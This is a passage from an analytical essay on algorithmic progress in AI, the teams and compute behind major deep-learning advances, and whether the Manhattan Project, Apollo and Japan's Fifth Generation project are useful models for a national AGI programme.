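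| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain. Measured this way, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the extrapolated gains. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

The exact figures are unreliable. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, or much further if the curves are not required to match the measured results. The two changes still account for most of the progress in all of these cases. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, which may exaggerate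 the difference. The figure for rebalancing relies on the original 2022 constants, which other researchers have corrected, and assumes that developers followed the faulty advice.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade for runs of 10^16 FLOP, which is less than hardware improved. But some evidence suggests faster progress on small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-2 was much larger than the models in the experiments, and training time also falls when engineers make the same calculations run faster.

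### Why the reference model matters

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. If developers trained a series of these models with more compute each year and changed nothing else, the models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

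This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for planning around the regular trend in algorithmic progress. If much of that trend comes from running the transformer at larger scales, the trend may be regular because spending on compute grew regularly. A developer who already uses transformers cannot multiply next year's extra compute by the historical rate of algorithmic progress, because part of that rate measures the transformer's growing advantage over a design that nobody uses any more.

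Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view, that efficiency gains come largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured is evidence against this for the changes they tested. But they tested no changes made after 2023 and could not test unpublished ones, and many small improvements might account for part of the missing 6.5.

### Better data

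Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining published training methods from different years with text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, the data improved efficiency 12-fold and the methods 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

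These results come from small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help large models less. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on methods mattered little. Much of that work made it possible to use more compute by keeping training stable and fast, a benefit that small-scale comparisons miss. For a state, better filtering looks more like engineering than research, because a team can try a new filter and measure the result within days. But most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting from it again are limited.

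### Three, six or sixty times a year

Estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year range from about threefold to about 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training and depends on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the threefold figure, now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepts that the error could be large.

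The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The paper first used families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. It then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data, so a lower estimate for the effect of compute means a higher one for methods and data. The three Llama families gave yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20. The full range ran from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

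The highest estimates are for catching up, which means matching an earlier model's performance with less compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given test score. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models. The author's personal estimate in the full post is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

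Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. This counts as a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Later models may also have been trained more for the tests, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer.

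If the compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, a follower could match it after two years with less than a two-hundredth of the original compute. That would help a state catch up with today's frontier, but the lower estimates are a better guide for a state that wants to be first to AGI, because it has no existing model to copy. Even those estimates include gains that came from larger computers.

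### What the transformer implies for a national project

If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, a state has fewer ideas to rediscover than one might infer from the yearly figures. The two changes that mattered most were published in 2017 and 2022, and anyone who trains a transformer with a good balance of model size and training data already uses both. The remaining work would then be mostly scaling, cleaning data and collecting small refinements, all of which a government can organize.

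No government could have scheduled the invention of the transformer before 2017. According to the fitted curves, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM. An LSTM also has to process a passage one token at a time, which makes it hard to spread the work across many chips. LSTMs would have kept improving, at least over the range tested, but investors might never have paid for that much compute, and scaling could have stalled.

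Architecture changed on this scale only once in the 11 years studied, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such an idea is needed, when the next might come, or whether AGI requires one. The history does suggest that compute helps people recognize good ideas. The transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest experiments, and an even better design might look worse than current ones until someone trained a large version. Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A state with a large cluster could test more candidates at large scale.

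### Were reasoning models a new idea?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The existing recipe was enough to produce o1 if the model was an extension of known reinforcement learning, but if it was a conceptual breakthrough, scaling required a new idea only seven years after the transformer.

Ho and colleagues call reasoning models a paradigm shift. Every model that advanced the frontier in their data after September 2024 was a reasoning model, and progress over the following year was slightly greater than the earlier trend would have predicted. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests, far more than any ordinary refinement in the ablations. That estimate excludes the extra compute these models use when they answer.

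The timing of the acceleration is less helpful. Ho and colleagues tested statistically for a change of pace and found that progress became nearly twice as fast from April 2024, months before o1 was released. But their test also detected accelerations in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models extended existing methods. Developers had used reinforcement learning on language models for years. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that it began to work for reasoning partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some reward, and partly because algorithms had improved. Ho also thinks that reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. Aschenbrenner had identified the need for something like self-play before o1 appeared, and competitors reproduced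 o1's results within months. Reasoning models were therefore easier to foresee than the transformer, although developers still had to work out how to build them.

Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. This suggests training had made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original could not solve however many attempts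 it had.

These results are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing abilities and longer training can add new ones. Both studies used models far smaller than today's frontier systems, so neither shows where the limit lies for those systems. The distinction may hardly matter to a user, because a correct proof that turns up once in a million attempts is useless unless something can pick it out. It matters more for planning, because if reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing abilities, each large advance will first need a stronger pre-trained model, and the shortage of training text will become a problem again.

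## The teams and budgets behind the main advances in deep learning

If AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer, a government will want to know what sort of team is likely to find it. A common account of the field's history is that a few people come up with each idea on modest hardware, and large teams with large budgets then show how much it matters. This account can be checked against the original papers. The answer matters mainly for reaching AGI and going beyond it.

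### Who built what, and on which machines

AlexNet, an image-recognition network designed by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won an annual competition in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, 2014) translated sentences with two LSTMs. The first turned the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second produced the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2014) suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck. They added attention, which gave the network access to whichever source words mattered for the next word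 of the translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017) built the transformer from attention, without the LSTM's word-by-word processing. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, 2018) made the first GPT by pre-training a transformer on ordinary text and adapting it to several language tasks.

The table gives the hardware and time for the best or final model in each case. GPUs, or graphics processors, suit neural networks because they do many calculations at once.

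| Advance | People named | Institution | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | University of Toronto | 2 GTX 580 GPUs | 5 to 6 days |
| Sequence-to-sequence learning, 2014 | 3 | Google | 8 GPUs | about 10 days |
| Attention, 2014 | 3 | Jacobs University Bremen and Université de Montréal | Quadro K6000 GPU | 10.5 days |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | Google, with one author from Toronto | 8 P100 GPUs | 3.5 days |
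| First GPT, 2018 | 4 | OpenAI | 8 GPUs | 1 month |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | OpenAI | V100 GPUs, number undisclosed | undisclosed |
| GPT-4, 2023 | more than 200 | OpenAI, with Microsoft's infrastructure | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| o1, first reasoning model, 2024 | more than 200 | OpenAI | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | more than 100 | Google | not compared | not compared |

The table includes Gemma 4 only for the length of the contributor list in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models rather than Google's flagship, so its hardware would be weak evidence of what a frontier system costs.

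The early training runs were cheap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting a much newer GPU costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, training the best transformer would have cost about $1,000 to $2,000, and training the first GPT about $9,000 to $17,000. Two other language models of the period were on a similar scale. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) reports that ELMo was trained on three GPUs for two weeks, and the smaller version of BERT on 16 of Google's own AI chips for four days.

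Team sizes are harder to compare. The early papers name the researchers, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also thanks OpenAI's finance, legal and recruiting staff and says that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to GPT-4". The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits people for legal work and for writing the blog post. Outsiders cannot tell from such lists how many people had the ideas behind GPT-4 or o1, and the number could be as small as eight, as it was for the transformer.

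### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Eight people showed that the transformer worked for translation, and four at OpenAI showed that pre-training made it useful for other language tasks. A larger team then used far more compute to show how much further the idea could go. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used its whole network for every token. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

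AlexNet fits only half of the pattern, because the same three people had the idea and proved that it worked by winning the competition. They did not need a large laboratory to confirm it. Even the transformer's inventors proved part of their case with relatively little compute, as their best model beat the previous record on English-to-German translation with less than a third of the training compute.

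GPT-3 is a different kind of exception. Its developers learned how well a large model could pick up tasks from a prompt by building one, which a team with eight GPUs could not have done. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data also came from an expensive programme of more than 400 training runs, so small teams on cheap hardware did not supply all the important ideas.

The early hardware was also modest only by later standards. Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained one of the largest networks of its type at the time, and their GPUs' memory limited its size. They expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". To recreate their conditions today, a government would have to give a small team access to computing hardware near the current limit, which costs far more than two graphics cards.

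### The dispute over small teams

The best-known statistical evidence that small teams produce more original work comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in Nature in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. To measure how far a paper displaced earlier work, they used this index:

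D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the paper but none of its references, which the index counts as disruptive. A score of −1 means that they always cite it together with at least one of its references, which the index counts as developing earlier work. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4.

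*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, the 2017 preprint by Wu, Wang and Evans, gives effect sizes from a slightly smaller collection. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. About two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for subject. The pattern held in 90 percent of disciplines, but computing and engineering were among the exceptions. The data on papers covered only journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the study is weak evidence about AI.

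*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) criticizes the index itself, because larger teams cite more references and a longer reference list lowers the score. Suppose the paper in the example had cited a few more well-known papers, and ten later papers cited those but not it. R would rise from 2 to 12 and the score would fall to 0.2, although the paper's influence would be the same. When Huang and Xie removed references at random until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on their own measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Solo papers averaged 0.19, and papers with ten or more authors averaged 0.25.

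Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They argue that the new measure makes almost every important paper look disruptive. If a paper has 5,000 citations and one of its references has 300, at most 300 later papers can cite both, so the score against that reference cannot fall below 0.88. Most reference lists contain many such little-cited papers, which raise the average. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one. One of these papers reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, from sodium soon after another group had made one from rubidium. Although the paper extended that earlier discovery, its score rose from −0.55 on the original index to +0.61 on the new one.

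Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas. This supports the 2019 paper's claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't test whether small teams produce more of the highly disruptive work. The dispute predates this exchange. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) noted that earlier regression studies had found a positive link between team size and disruption, or none. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) defended the negative link and warned that counting citations for only five years can make it look positive. Since the direction of the effect depends on the measure, a government should not fund small teams based on this statistic alone.

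### What the papers leave out

A table of famous papers also omits the teams that failed. If most attempts come from small teams, many successes will too, even if each small team has no better chance than a large one. Testing whether small teams do better would require counting failed attempts, which researchers seldom publish. Huang and Xie compared Nobel-winning papers with ordinary papers from the same fields and decades, and found that the Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average and the ordinary ones 2.22.

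The papers also benefited from work that other people had paid for. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million images labelled by online workers. It also used a type of unit and a training technique from recent publications. Vaswani and colleagues took attention from the 2014 work and cited several earlier uses of self-attention, the form they made central. A state that had funded only these eleven authors, and not the datasets, competitions and open publication they relied on, might have got nothing.

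Unreported trials add to the cost. A footnote in the transformer paper credits one author with evaluating "countless model variants", which the published training time excludes. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a study of English-to-Czech translation, suggests how much computing such trials can take. Its experiments used about four years of GPU time, of which the best model accounted for less than 5 percent (eight GPUs for eight days). At Denain and Wu's prices, the whole study would have cost roughly $50,000 to $105,000. Such costs would make early research more expensive than the table suggests, but a university could still have afforded it.

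### Experiments cost more than the final run

Frontier laboratories now spend more than any university can, and most of the money does not go into the training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
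|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. About 40 percent of MiniMax's total came from a single video model, and leaving out that model's family would lower the company's share to about 12 percent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

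If OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything except final runs, an idea from its research today may be expensive, even if few people thought of it. Not all of that sum went toward finding new ideas, because according to Epoch AI it includes "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run and are closer to engineering tests. The Czech translation study also used most of its compute on experiments, so the proportion is not new. The larger change is in how much compute it takes to convince anyone that an idea will work in a frontier model.

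A small team can still come up with an important new method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the attention and reinforcement learning methods that DeepSeek developed with relatively little compute. It adds that laboratories with less compute may be more willing to take risks, because a failed run costs them less. They are at a disadvantage when they have to test whether a method that works in a small model also works in a large one.

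A follower might avoid much of this expense by learning from the leaders what works. It should then be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs, as MiniMax did. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation, which would have helped. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show how much followers save. Any saving would apply only to matching today's frontier.

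### Backing teams without knowing which will succeed

A government that cannot tell which small team will succeed can afford to fund many. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. With 2 percent of that, a government could give 100 teams $10 million each. If each team had an independent 1 percent chance of finding the missing idea, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent. Nobody knows the real chance, and it would be much lower if every team worked on variations of the transformer. Still, funding many different approaches costs little compared with scaling, and a national project could pay for both.

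James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, recommends this approach. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he advises funders to act "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and expect most projects to fail. But his own data suggest that small grants are not enough. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write proposals to suit reviewers, or that a funded plan may commit a team to its original idea. A government that asks its leading experts to rank the 100 applications could therefore fund only projects that fit what those experts already believe.

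Another option is to back people with a record of success. Sutskever is an author of the AlexNet, sequence-to-sequence, first GPT and GPT-3 papers. *ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, lists Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, as an author of o1 in its references. This method would have missed AlexNet's two junior authors before 2012, and once such people are famous, every laboratory wants to hire them.

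Small teams would also need a way to test their ideas at scale. A state could reserve part of its main cluster for outside proposals and give each proposal more compute as it passed larger tests. The people running the large project should not control that reserve alone, because they would have to give up chips to test a possible replacement for their own method.

A country can also benefit from an idea it didn't fund. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within a year OpenAI had used it to build the first GPT. A country with a strong engineering team could once rely on other people's research. Now that leading laboratories keep their best methods secret, it has more reason to pay for small research teams of its own.

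## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo knew before they began

American officials who want a large AI programme usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Both started after other people had found the main ideas, whereas a government that funds small research teams is still looking for an idea. Whether the two projects are good models for building AGI depends on how much their planners already knew. The Soviet atomic bomb project is a closer precedent for a state that only wants to match today's frontier.

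### The bomb in 1942

The US Army took charge of the bomb project in the summer of 1942. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, and physicists soon showed that each split releases two or three more neutrons. If each split causes two others, about 80 doublings will split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 in roughly a millionth of a second.

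A lump of uranium that is too small loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a chain reaction. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is called the critical mass. In 1941 a British committee estimated that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so the estimate was far too low, but it was good enough to show that an aircraft could carry the bomb. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

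In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar writes that the bomb's essential theory was completed in a study at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. He quotes Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb, as saying that the Manhattan Project was "mostly engineering".

The largest engineering problem was to separate uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, from uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. One method, gaseous diffusion, forces a uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they get through slightly more often. Physicists could calculate how many barriers this would take from the masses of the two molecules, which are 349 and 352 units:

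1. Each barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043.
2. Going from 0.7 to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising that ratio from 0.0072 to 9, a factor of about 1,240.
3. Multiplying 1.0043 by itself about 1,660 times gives 1,240, so the gas needs at least 1,660 stages.

The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had nearly 3,000 stages. Construction began in 1943, before anyone had a barrier that could withstand the corrosive gas. The planners took that risk knowing roughly how large the plant would have to be and what the barrier had to do.

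The Manhattan Project also developed several methods at once in case some failed. Oak Ridge enriched uranium with powerful magnets as well as by diffusion, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, another bomb material. No enrichment method worked well enough alone, so by 1945 the engineers were running three in series, with each plant further enriching the output of the one before.

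Having a backup mattered again at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Its physicists had planned to use a gun design for the plutonium bomb, firing one piece of the metal at another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that splits spontaneously, which would start the reaction early and blow the pieces apart. They turned to implosion, a technique Jogalekar calls completely novel at the time, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had the uranium bomb, which used the simpler gun design, but it would have had far fewer weapons.

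Little of the Manhattan Project's money went to the scientists. According to Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 percent of the budget and Los Alamos took 4 percent. By contrast, only a small share of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The categories do not match exactly, but a company that already knew how to reach its goal would probably use less of its compute for exploration.

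The Manhattan Project's planners knew the route to a bomb but could not reliably predict its cost. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, guessed that it would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, and the project employed 125,000 people at its peak. Wellerstein explains that secrecy helped the project survive the overrun, because Bush and his colleagues hid from most of Congress what the money was for.

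### The Moon in 1961

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one man in space, for 15 minutes. But the goal was exact: to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade. Newton's mechanics gave the path, and the rocket equation gave the size of the vehicle:

starting mass / final mass = e^(change in speed / exhaust speed)

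Leaving the Earth's surface for the Moon takes a change in speed of about 12.5 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 4 kilometres a second, the rocket has to start about 23 times as heavy as it finishes. Engineers could therefore tell in 1961 that they needed a much bigger rocket, and roughly how big.

Apollo's engineers did not know how to build all of it when they began. The main engine of the Saturn V rocket burned so unevenly in early tests that it could destroy itself. The engineers had no theory that showed them how to fix this, so they set off small explosives inside running engines and changed the design until the flame steadied by itself. NASA did not choose among three possible ways of getting to the Moon and back until 1962. The chosen plan required two spacecraft to dock in lunar orbit, and no crew had yet docked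 two spacecraft anywhere.

| Test | The bomb in 1942 | The Moon landing in 1961 | AGI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specified end state? | Yes: a bomb that an aircraft can carry | Yes: a man lands and returns | Loosely: definitions differ |
| Is there proof that it is possible? | By calculation, then a working reactor | By calculation and early space flights | The human brain, though not for machines built by the recipe |
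| Is the route known? | In outline, with separation unsolved | In outline, with several machines unbuilt | Disputed |
| Can anyone measure partial progress? | Yes: in grams of bomb material | Yes: in thrust, weight and days in orbit | Partly: tests saturate and omit some abilities |
| Can managers divide and schedule the work? | Yes, with large overruns | Yes | Yes for scaling, no for a missing idea |

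The planners of both projects had no working example to copy and relied on theories that could predict how a machine would behave before anyone built it. People who want to build AGI have a working example in the brain, but no theory, scaling laws included, predicts how much compute or training would match it.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate that each programme cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or $100 billion today. That is roughly twice what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The 0.4 percent figure fits the most expensive year better than the average. The bomb's $2 billion, spread over three wartime years, comes to about 0.3 percent of GDP a year. NASA as a whole took nearly twice Apollo's share in the mid-1960s.

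### Who uses the analogies, and for what

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give parts of the AI industry a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others at its suppliers. These measures would help with a shortage of chips or electrical equipment, but would help much less if AGI depends on an idea that researchers have not yet had.

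In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the history of the bomb to predict when the state will act on AI. He notes that Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 led only to a small committee, and that Fermi waited months for $6,000. A full-scale effort began in December 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. He expects AI to follow the same course, with a government project under way by 2027 or 2028, probably as a joint venture with the companies. He wants one because of espionage, safety and the question of who should command such a powerful technology, not because he thinks officials are better at research. But his prediction assumes that results from scaling will convince scientists as calculations about the bomb did.

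The Genesis Mission is the largest official programme to use the comparison, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, not to build AGI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order tells the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories in one platform. Researchers are to use the platform on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the programme in similar terms, although it also says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence".

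Genesis is also organized unlike the Manhattan Project. Scientific American reported at the time that the order set no budget. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and federal commitments to the mission had passed $5 billion. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. That arrangement suits a collection of research problems. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure either, so officials may struggle to tell whether the mission has worked.

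Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and run by civilians. They argue that a secret military project would lose the public's trust, and that AI, unlike a bomb, is valuable only if people use it throughout the economy. They also doubt that the United States would beat China at building power stations and data centres, since China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. Their programme would spread AI through schools, hospitals and small firms, and would fund alternatives to the methods companies now favour.

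Their case for openness is stronger than their comparison with Apollo. Apollo had one destination and a known way to get there, whereas their programme has many goals and deliberately supports competing methods. Apollo was also less admired than they suggest. Wellerstein points out that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda.

### What the critics say about theory, endpoints and ownership

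Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, compares the commission's proposal to a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s. In *Laughable Madness* he argues that the bomb was based on a theory that many scientists had tested, and that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Alchemists also had impressive equipment, but they could not know that their goal was out of reach because they did not know what matter was made of.

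Engineers have often managed without a theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before anyone explained the limits on their efficiency, and engineers still needed trial and error to develop the Saturn V's engine in the 1960s. Defenders of the recipe can also point to language models that already work and have kept gaining abilities, whereas alchemists never had a process that made a little gold and then more each year. Thórisson predicted that a crash project would bring only a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI, but that forecast looks too pessimistic given AI's advances in mathematics since then.

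Working models show that today's frontier AI is possible. They show only that current methods go further toward AGI than many critics expected, and AGI may still require an idea those methods lack. Zhu Songchun compares this to a climber on Everest, who can gain height every day and still have no means of reaching the Moon.

If frontier AI is missing an idea, the years before the Manhattan Project are a better guide than the project itself. Jogalekar makes this argument about a programme to map the brain, which he says should be compared to the work small groups did on atoms and nuclei in the 1930s. He says that work would have been hard to do inside a secret military project with a single goal. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China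 is now the country applying them.

AGI also lacks an agreed test for success. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew it had succeeded after the first test explosion, as Joseph Martin and Marta Halina, who study the history and philosophy of science, observe in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but also says they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are two different targets, so a contractor could claim to have met the first while Congress was still waiting for the second. Officials could choose a narrower goal, such as finding faults in software, but the project would then be for that task and not for AGI.

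Ownership has also changed. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a column published in Arabic, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy, and AI as a product of search and online advertising companies, increasingly financed by Wall Street. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, likewise thinks governments have lost the chance to monopolize the technology. Private ownership does not rule out a national project, since DuPont built the Hanford reactors and many other companies worked on the bomb under the government's plan. But AI companies now hold most of the plans for AI.

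Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. Martin and Halina, writing around 2019, criticized the analogy partly because no AI effort came near the Manhattan Project's cost, which they put at $30 billion in then-current dollars. One company now spends more than that on compute in a year. They suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison, because private owners built it piece by piece before governments regulated it. The grid comparison fits the spread of AI better than it fits frontier training, which a few companies carry out at enormous cost.

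### Japan's Fifth Generation project

People who cite Manhattan and Apollo seldom mention state programmes that had money, talent and a schedule but not the right idea. The most relevant example is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, because its goal was AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 and spent about $400 million on it over the next decade. The plan was to build computers that could reason, hold a conversation and translate between languages. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed the work at a new institute in Tokyo, with young researchers on loan from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC.

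Fuchi bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "this bolt is steel" and "steel rusts in salt water", and the computer works out what follows from them. The researchers believed a machine would behave intelligently if it could draw such inferences fast enough from a large enough store of knowledge. They designed a programming language and special computers to run it, with many processors working in parallel.

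The ministry could easily follow the work. The plan allowed three years for basic components, four for larger subsystems and three for a complete prototype. It also set a target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. By the project's own account, its final machines reached the lower end of that range, and the largest had 512 processors.

The faster machines still could not converse or translate as planned, because people had to write the rules by hand and nobody could write down enough of what an ordinary person knows. Systems built this way worked in narrow fields but failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. The special hardware also lost its advantage as ordinary computers improved. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone and began its next computing programme, which included research on neural networks.

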